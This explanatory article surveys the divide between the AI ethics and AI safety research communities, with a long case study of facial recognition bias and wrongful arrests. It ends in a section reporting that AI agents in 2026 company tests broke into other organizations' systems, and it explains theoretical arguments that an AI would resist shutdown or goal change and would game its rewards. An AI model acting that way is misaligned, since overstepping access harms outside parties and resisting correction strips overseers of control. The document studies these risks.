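# Present and Future Harms of AI: The Divide Between Two Research Communities and Their Common Ground

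## The two research communities and what divides them

Research on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) comes largely from two communities. The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems already in use, such as programs that rank job applicants or score defendants for a court. The AI safety community tries to make AI systems reliable and controllable, and its members worry most about catastrophe from systems more advanced than today's. People in both communities think technology companies take too little responsibility for what they build, but the two sides have spent much of the past decade arguing over which harms should take priority.

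Accounts of the argument usually contrast "present" harms with "future" ones. These labels fit some cases well and others badly, and some of the misunderstanding between the communities comes from treating several differences as one.

### Harm, risk and other terms

Harm means damage to people's lives, health, livelihoods, rights or shared institutions. Risk is the possibility of harm, and estimating it requires judging how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Safety engineers for aircraft and chemical plants list the ways a system could fail, estimate how likely each failure is, and look for ways to reduce the total risk. Many people multiply likelihood by severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people counts the same as the certain loss of a thousand lives. This method works well when the probability comes from records of past accidents. No such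 records exist for a machine that nobody has built yet, and people disagree about what to do in that case.

A documented harm is recorded damage to identifiable people. An anticipated harm is damage that has not happened yet but that researchers infer from trends, tests, theory or expert judgement. Critics of AI safety often call anticipated harms "speculative", a word that covers different grounds for worry, from a thought experiment to a laboratory result that several teams have repeated.

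An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. General-purpose AI refers to models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

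The names of the two communities cause offence. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that discriminatory policing software doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects. Calling only one side "ethics" is no better, because concern for future generations is also an ethical position.

### Where AI safety came from

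The worry that machines could escape human control is older than the research community now focused on it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Five years later, the statistician I.J. Good imagined a machine that could improve its own design and far surpass human intelligence. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Early predictions of human-level AI then failed. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, describes how most AI researchers turned to narrow programs for single tasks and came to see talk of thinking machines as a threat to their respectability.

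The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom revived the subject, Yudkowsky in a 2008 essay and Bostrom in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought it wide attention. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. People can build a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take power, and may do so fairly soon.
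2. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so nothing guarantees that such a machine would value human welfare.
3. Whatever its goal, the machine would achieve more of it by staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing that goal.
4. Unless its builders had matched its goals closely to human values, it would therefore come into conflict with people, and people might lose.

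Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes mostly with AI safety, admits that this is not a proof but thinks it would be foolish to ignore it.

In 2016 Dario Amodei and five co-authors turned the philosophical worry into an engineering agenda, in a paper called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A cleaning robot can illustrate its five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
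- Reward hacking: the robot earns points for each mess it clears, so it makes messes to clear.
- Scalable oversight: the owner cannot watch every room, and the robot has to learn from occasional feedback.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into a socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: the robot learned its job in offices and now has to work in a factory.

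None of this requires superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that Amodei and colleagues wrote about "unintended and harmful behavior" in real-world systems. That phrase covers many failures in ordinary software.

The community grew quickly around then. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists a landmark conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, the opening of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, and a conference at Asilomar in January 2017 whose principles several thousand AI researchers signed. Philanthropists and technology leaders also took an interest. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with the resources they have, prioritizes preventing extinction because so many future lives depend on it. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that made advanced AI one of its causes, said in 2016 that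 it cared more about developments that would affect more people more deeply.

The AI safety community spread many of its ideas outside universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces their spread through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. As late as 2021, AI safety had regular workshops at the large machine-learning conferences but no independent conference, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021).

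### Where AI ethics came from

AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the study of how technology and society shape each other), and it has no single book comparable to Bostrom's. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) recounts how the field gained momentum when AI systems in use began to do visible damage. One early landmark was "Big Data's Disparate Impact", a 2016 law-review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on how software that learns from past decisions can reproduce past discrimination.

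The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, opened in November 2017. Two annual conferences followed in 2018: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Funding is a source of tension between the two communities. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that people who drew attention to algorithmic harms struggled to get funding, and that some suffered professionally for raising them. They also record that some people in AI safety dispute that there is an imbalance in resources.

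The two communities' different origins affect how their researchers explain a failure. Roytburg and Miller (2025) observe in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that AI safety researchers often trace it to a badly specified objective, while AI ethics researchers trace it to a social system whose old inequalities the software encodes and spreads. Suppose a hiring tool gives women lower scores because it learned from a company's past hires, who were mostly men. An AI safety researcher might look for a better objective, or for a test that catches the fault before release. An AI ethics researcher would also want to know who chose the objective, whether the employer should use such a tool at all, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

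The two communities also use different methods. AI safety researchers forecast future capabilities, run standard tests on models, attack models to find weaknesses, and study their internal workings. Interviews, fieldwork and research designed together with affected people are more established in AI ethics. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from across both fields and interviewed 17. Researchers with technical specialities tended to value research on human participants less and to collaborate less across disciplines, but several technical interviewees complained that their colleagues reduce complicated harms to a single score. Most participants came through a conference that deliberately mixes the two communities, so the survey probably missed many people who want no contact with the other community. Co-authorship records don't have this sampling problem, and they also show that the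 communities work mostly apart.

### Four questions behind "present" and "future"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the meaning of "near-term" and "long-term" often changed halfway through a writer's definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced. A problem that exists today and will get much worse with better AI fits both definitions.

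Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions: impacts (when the harm occurs), certainty (how certain it is), extremity (how severe it is) and capabilities (how capable the system that causes it must be). Each dimension has a range of values. The table shows roughly where three examples fall.

| Question | Biased hiring tool | AI-assisted pandemic | Slow concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
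| When does the harm occur? | Now | It has not happened; it could happen soon | It may start now and peak decades later |
| How certain is it? | Fairly certain: auditors can measure bias in a tool | Disputed: tests show how much a model helps, but not whether anyone will use the help | Early stages are observable; the end point is an inference |
| How severe is it? | Serious for each applicant, but no threat to a society's survival | Possibly millions of deaths | Anything from unfair markets to a lasting loss of political freedom |
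| How capable must the system be? | Modestly: it sorts applications | Capable of expert-level help with biology | Today's systems may be enough; better ones would speed it up |

Only the hiring tool counts as "present" on every question. The pandemic is an anticipated harm of the most extreme kind, but a person causes it deliberately, and no machine escapes human control. Concentration of power is even harder to place, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini count private concentration of power among the standard topics of AI ethics and also find permanent political disempowerment among the catastrophes that AI safety researchers list. In this context, some researchers speak of accumulative existential risk, which arises from many smaller harms that wear society down rather than from one decisive event.

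Treating these questions as one has led people to argue about different things. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on it arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's interpretation, the real disagreement was about whether work done today on such a distant problem is important and likely to succeed, and the survey had little relevance to that question.

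Much of the divide may come from a trade-off between certainty and severity. The worst imaginable outcomes tend to have the least evidence, so a researcher who insists on solid evidence and one who prioritizes the largest stakes will choose different problems even if they agree on every fact. Moral views add to the divide. Someone who thinks the worst-off have first claim on help will probably work on discrimination, while someone who gives future generations equal weight may well work on extinction. Beliefs about the pace of AI also matter, because if large advances are close, preparing for them cannot wait until today's problems are solved.

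The four questions also show that a two-way split leaves little room for the lasting effects of existing systems, such as what decades of automated decisions might do to inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in this gap, so they had an interest in finding it neglected, but the gap does follow from their scheme. The old labels have also become outdated. In 2024, Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" because many leading experts by then expected the critical advances within years, whereas forecasts in 2020 had usually put them decades away.

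### Early attempts at reconciliation

Proposals to reconcile the two communities appeared soon after the dispute began. Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and cited as representative a 2016 newspaper article in which Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called worry about superintelligence a distraction from sexism and racism in existing systems. Her article is an early statement of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention or resources for documented harms. Baum found the dispute ironic because the principle that all lives count equally underlies opposition to racial bias, yet extending it to the enormous number of people not yet born can lead someone to neglect racial bias in favour of humanity's long-run survival.

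Baum proposed dividing the field instead into "societalists", who want AI to benefit society over whatever period, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists could work together on professional norms, on techniques that make any AI system more beneficial, and on policy. But many of the people Baum called presentists were engineers who preferred practical problems and had little in common with AI ethics researchers beyond a dislike of predictions. The proposal could unite societalists against indifference to AI's effects on society, but it leaves open how they should divide a budget.

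Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the divide a mistake and argued that each side could serve its own goals by reading the other's work. Research directions and policies chosen now could shape what happens much later, so people who care about the distant future should pay attention to current issues. People who work on current issues could use the other side's experience in forecasting and planning for contingencies.

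Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed a more exact idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas suggested four areas for them: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, the protection of public debate from disinformation, and the protection of citizens from surveillance and manipulation. For example, one person can support a limit on mass surveillance to protect privacy today, while another supports it to guard against a regime that could use AI to make its values permanent.

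They acknowledged that such an agreement can break as soon as circumstances change, since nobody has worked out how far it extends, and that it may cut short a conversation that would have led to a better policy. It can also end up as only a vague principle, such as a promise of "responsible" AI, that commits no one to anything. To address these weaknesses, they proposed tying each agreement to a specific, workable policy.

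### Objections to the picture of two camps

All these proposals assume two sides to reconcile. Bristow and colleagues accept that the communities differ, above all over how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. But they regard the picture of two opposed camps as a stereotype that worsens the conflict between them. An open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems had brought that conflict to wide attention.

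The two camps agree on a fair amount. Both want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals. Both blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for many of the problems, and both favour assessing a system's likely effects in advance, with advice from many disciplines. Both also seem to fear that design flaws will be harder to reverse once the technology is established. Many people belong to neither camp: security professionals, open-source developers, people outside the rich countries, and "accelerationists" who want AI to advance faster. Opinions on whether current systems are a real breakthrough, or whether companies profit from talk of extinction, also don't divide neatly between the camps.

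The argument is persuasive about individuals but less so about institutions, which can stay separate even when their members' opinions overlap. Parts of it are also hard to check, because Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect the people concerned and offer only their own belief that opponents of bridge-building are a minority.

One of those opponents, the linguist Emily Bender, argues in her July 2023 essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical" that AI ethics and AI safety were never a single community that could split. The historical record largely supports this. The line of thought from Wiener and Good to Bostrom that led to AI safety has little to do with the critical theory and discrimination law that shaped AI ethics, and each community built its own institutions. Bo and colleagues do name some common ancestors, including technology ethics and safety engineering,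 but these are remote.

Calling the divide a "split" suggests that the two communities belong together and should reconcile. Some in AI ethics see the origins of AI safety as a reason to keep their distance. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up the argument of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace AI safety to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they connect to the eugenics tradition. Defenders reply that this argument merges distinct ideas and that the case for preventing a catastrophe should be judged on its own merits. They are right that a community's origins cannot settle how likely loss of control is, but those origins can help explain which harms the community was slow to notice.

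### A definition of AI safety that covers all harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a definition of AI safety that would remove the boundary between the two communities. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so work on bias, privacy and misinformation counts as fully as work on superintelligence. They argue that many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that in practice researchers in the field often act as though it covered only catastrophes from future systems, or only engineering methods.

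They argue that the wider definition better explains what existing research has in common, since most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on current models and has no special tie to extinction. They also argue that large and small harms have overlapping causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. Finally, they warn that a field that automatically puts catastrophe first will overlook useful work on other harms and leave the relevant experts out of policy discussions. They conclude that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on both kinds of harm should appear at the same conferences.

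Catastrophic risks could then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it was expected to prevent the most harm. But their comparison assumes a community that already ranks projects by expected harm prevented. To estimate that figure, actual funders must decide how much weight to give a severe but uncertain harm relative to a milder, documented one, which the two communities already disagree about.

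The definition also leaves out part of AI ethics, as its proponents acknowledge. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or what justice requires for people a system has already wronged, are not mainly about reducing harm. For example, a rejected job applicant may be owed an explanation even if it prevents no future mistake.

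## Facial recognition as evidence of present harm

AI ethics researchers often point to facial recognition to show that AI can already harm people. Laboratories have measured its errors, police have made arrests based on them, and some of the people arrested have sued the police. Those who argue that documented harms deserve priority over anticipated ones often have such cases in mind.

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity score passes a threshold that the operator chooses. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between different people but causes the software to miss more genuine matches. Unlocking a phone takes a one-to-one comparison between the person holding it and its owner. Police usually need a one-to-many search, which compares a picture of an unknown suspect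 with every photograph in a database and lists the people who look most similar.

### The first audits

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In two widely used sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the faces were lighter-skinned, so a program could fail on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each by gender and skin type. The programs got the gender wrong for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

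*Gender Shades* showed that a good average can hide a very bad result for one group. It tested how well software guesses gender, which is a different task from recognizing a person, so it can't show that police software misidentifies Black suspects, although people sometimes cite it for that. The audit also changed the products. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated it for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies from the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

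According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* also prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test facial recognition itself for demographic differences. In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 algorithms from 99 developers, tested on about 18 million photographs from police, visa and border records. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms falsely matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training photographs matter.

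In NIST's tests of one-to-many searches, which used 1.6 million FBI mugshots, Black women had the highest rates of false matches. NIST considered errors in these searches particularly important because they could lead to false accusations. It also found that some algorithms had no large gap between groups, and that the most equitable algorithms were among the most accurate.

The industry replied that the error rates were tiny, however much they differed between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that only four of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false-match rate above 1% for any group. This is a fair point about a single comparison, but a police search makes millions of comparisons, so even a low rate can produce many false matches.

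### How a small error rate produces many suspects

The number of false matches in a search is roughly the number of photographs in the database multiplied by the false-match rate. In its current tests, last updated in March 2025, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false-match rate is 3 in 100,000. The table applies that rate, and one ten times higher, to databases of different sizes.

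| Photographs searched | Expected false matches at 3 in 100,000 | Expected false matches at 30 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 1 million | 30 | 300 |
| 19 million | 570 | 5,700 |

The database in the last row is roughly the size of the British police database. Even if it contains the culprit's photograph, a search returns 570 wrong matches along with the right one, or 5,700 for a group with ten times the error rate. If the culprit has never had a police photograph taken, every match is wrong.

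Police could not investigate 570 people for each crime, so they need a stricter threshold or a short list of the best matches. A stricter threshold reduces errors but does not remove the disparity. At a false-match rate of *f*, the chance that a search of *N* photographs produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If the rate is 1 in 100 million for the first group, a search of 19 million photographs for someone from that group has about a 17% chance of implicating an innocent person. If the rate is ten times higher for the second group, the chance is about 85%.

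This arithmetic gives only a rough estimate. NIST measures its false-match rate on pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Such pairs are easier to confuse than two people picked at random, so a mixed database should produce fewer errors than the table shows. NIST also warns that the multiplication works only for software that searches by making a series of one-to-one comparisons. Some products search differently, so their error rates have to be measured by testing whole searches.

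### The British police tests

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, commissioned such a test of the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the database holds about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody and that police run around 25,000 searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested software using photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some teenage police cadets. The researchers searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In 3,513 searches, the database included the volunteer's own photograph, and with no minimum similarity score, the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches,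 the researchers left it out, so any match was false.

| Threshold | Found the right person | False match, all volunteers | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, 5.5% of searches for Black volunteers and 4.0% of those for Asian volunteers gave a false match, against 0.04% for white volunteers. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a comparison by ethnicity alone would have missed that women accounted for most of the false matches among Black volunteers. Only 60 Black women took part, and the standard error on their rate is 2.6 percentage points, so the exact ratio between groups is uncertain, though the gap is clear.

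The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. White men account for 69% of those arrests but would make up 29% of the false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Black women account for 1% of the arrests and would make up 9%.

The harm therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Citing internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing a potential match also fell, from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

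The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office says that at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, learned of the bias only about a week before the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had deployed the technology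 without adequate safeguards.

The test could understate or overstate how often false matches harm people. Most of its photographs were sharp and well posed, whereas police often work with blurred frames from security cameras. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which creates more chances for a false match. On the other hand, the laboratory tested only the software. In practice, a trained operator and then an investigating officer review the results, and they may reject a false match before it affects anyone.

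### From a false match to a jail cell

People have not always caught the error. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, was looking for someone who had presented an allegedly fraudulent cheque at a bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), facial recognition pointed to Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested and jailed in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented.

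Osorio is suing the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. The complaint alleges that the detective relied on the match alone, although the department's policy treats facial recognition only as a source of leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective could not, at this stage, claim the immunity that often protects officials from lawsuits. The ruling does not decide whether the detective is liable.

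Similar failures appear in other cases:

- Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber in Florida, spent a night in jail for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away at the time.
- US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, as TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports.
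- Porcha Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention over a carjacking while eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, a detail in the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

Asking a witness to confirm the match may not help. The software picks out people who resemble the suspect, so if police put the top match in a line-up beside people who look less like the suspect, the witness is likely to choose the match too. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only check was an officer comparing the two pictures, already knowing what the software had suggested.

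The highest count of wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches comes from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), published in June, describes him as one of 15 people in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested this way. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, and the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) counted at least eight in January 2025. All of these counts are minimums. Entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describe defendants who did not know that facial recognition had played a part in their arrest.

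Many of these arrests depended on both a false match and a poor police investigation. An officer could have checked the suspect's alibi, but without the match, police in Jacksonville Beach would have had little reason to look for a crabber hundreds of miles away.

The role of racial bias is harder to establish. Most of the known victims are Black, though Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that Dillon is white. Higher error rates for Black faces would produce this disparity, but so would searching for Black suspects more often or using a database with a disproportionate number of Black people. Fifteen cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

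Shops have made the same kind of mistake. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the regulators found more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

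### Clearview AI and the loss of privacy

All of these people suffered because the software was wrong, whereas the case of Clearview AI, a New York company, concerns software that works well. Clearview copied photographs of faces from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, and sold police a search engine that could identify a stranger from a photograph. When the journalist Kashmir Hill brought the company to wide attention in the *New York Times* in January 2020, it had more than 3 billion images. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority put the figure at more than 30 billion.

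Regulators in several countries found this illegal. Canada's privacy commissioners concluded in 2021 that Clearview was carrying out mass surveillance, and compared its effect to keeping everyone in a permanent police line-up. European authorities objected that the company had no legal basis for processing facial data and did not respect people's right to see or delete it. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total of these fines to €95.7 million.

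The fines have had little visible effect. Clearview argued that European law does not apply to a company with no offices or customers in the European Union. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, saying that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. Britain fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because it found that Clearview served only foreign law-enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back.

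Lawsuits in the United States achieved more, largely because Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide, and to all public bodies in Illinois for five years. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement of further claims. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so the people whose faces it had collected received a claim to 23% of the company, a stake then valued at about $52 million, and their compensation depends on how well the company does.

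Facial recognition can do harm even when it is accurate. A perfect system would identify every person at a demonstration or outside an abortion clinic, and people who expect to be identified may stay away. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, therefore opposes police use of the technology whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

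Regulators have established what Clearview collected and which rights it violated. Unlike the damage from wrongful arrests, the resulting damage to people's lives is mostly inferred, because someone who avoids a protest leaves no record and someone whose photograph a stranger has searched may never find out. Whether violating a right is in itself a harm is a moral question that an audit cannot settle.

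### The reply from police and vendors

Police and vendors say much of the evidence describes old products or bad practice. Cognitec told Biometric Update that British police were using a version from 2020 and that several upgrades had since reduced its bias. NIST's results partly support this. The group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, had a false-match rate of 1.9% with Cognitec's software in 2018 and 0.5% with the version submitted in 2024. The newer rate is still more than a hundred times the overall false-match rate NIST uses to set the threshold.

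Biometric Update describes the gaps between groups as very low for the top-ranked algorithms in NIST's latest tests. Patrick Grother, who works on those tests, lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk in slides that otherwise show broad gains, including one company's falling error rates from 2017 to 2026. Suspects don't benefit from most of this improvement if their local police never update their software.

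Britain is replacing its software with an algorithm from the French company Idemia. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest search tests. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's test, it has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. By November 2026, officials were calling it "without bias" in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

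That goes further than the test summary. "No significant variation" means that any differences could have been due to chance. The same was true of the old software at a threshold of 0.85, even though 1.2% of its searches for Black women gave a false match and none of its searches for white women did. The new algorithm may well be much better, but the result also depends on which threshold police choose and whether they keep to it. The Home Office had planned operational tests for early 2026 and now expects forces to be able to introduce the algorithm from 2027.

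Police also argue that human checks prevent most of the harm. The Home Office says officers treat a match as intelligence rather than evidence and must look for other evidence before acting on it. Wilding and Boffey found that, as of November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. This contrasts with the American record, but the finding relies on police to report their own mistakes, and nobody knows how many people British officers have questioned because of a false match.

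Live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, has a good record on accuracy. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the London Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. The rate of false alerts was 0.0003%. A short watchlist helps because each face is compared with fewer people, which leaves fewer chances for a false match, as the first and last rows of the false-match table show.

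The few errors still affect people. Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, says police held him for 30 minutes after a false alert while he proved who he was. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police suspended their cameras over possible problems with accuracy and bias.

The Home Office credits a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites a 10.5% fall in crime there from the year before. The arrests are a documented benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence of a benefit because the Home Office gives no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras.

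Live facial recognition also reduces privacy when it is accurate. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The system had correctly identified the other 79 too, and they were stopped as a result. Many people will think this was justified, but police can use the same cameras to look for anyone they add to the list. The government plans a law that would allow police to use live recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present, and a watchdog that could seek a court order against forces that break the rules.

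### From known cases to total harm

The audits show how the software fails, and the court cases identify people who were jailed partly because of those failures. Few anticipated harms have evidence of this quality. The total damage is much harder to estimate. The number of wrongful arrests depends on how many searches police run, how often a search points to an innocent person, and how often officers then arrest that person without catching the mistake. Britain publishes approximate figures for searches, but only laboratory estimates exist for false matches, and there is no reliable figure for uncorrected mistakes. American police departments disclose even less. It is therefore unclear whether only fifteen cases are known because serious errors are rare or because most are never discovered.

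Forecasts have the same problem. Lower error rates may not mean fewer victims if police run many more searches, and the government has funded a threefold increase in live-recognition vans in England and Wales. More accurate software should lead to fewer arrests of the wrong person, but it would also help a government follow its opponents, which some researchers regard as a possible step towards catastrophe. Records of past mistakes can't show how likely that is, because it would depend on the software working correctly.

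## AI agents that escaped company tests in 2026 as evidence of loss of control

Until 2026, researchers who worried about loss of control had no documented harm comparable to a wrongful arrest. They relied on theory, AI models' behavior in staged tests, and experts' estimates. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents in their tests had broken into other organizations' computer systems. These break-ins were part of the harm the researchers had anticipated, although people disagree about how large a part.

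### Evidence before the incidents

A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe usually depends on a chain of steps. For loss of control, a simple version is:

1. AI agents take serious actions that nobody asked for.
2. People fail to stop them in time.
3. The agents gain enough computing power, money or influence to resist correction.
4. People never regain control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects.

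A forecaster estimates the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each given the ones before it. Someone who puts the four steps at 50%, 20%, 20% and 50% gets a total of 1%, which rises to 2% once the first step happens. Someone who had given the first step 90%, and the others the same probabilities, would only go from 1.8% to 2%. The same event can therefore double one person's estimate and barely change another's. It can also change the probabilities of the later steps, for example if it shows that people notice problems more slowly than anyone had assumed.

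Theory is mainly relevant to the first and third steps. Häggström sets out the argument that a machine with almost any goal would achieve more of it by gathering resources and staying switched on. This is a reason to expect trouble, but it can't be used to calculate how often or how soon trouble would occur.

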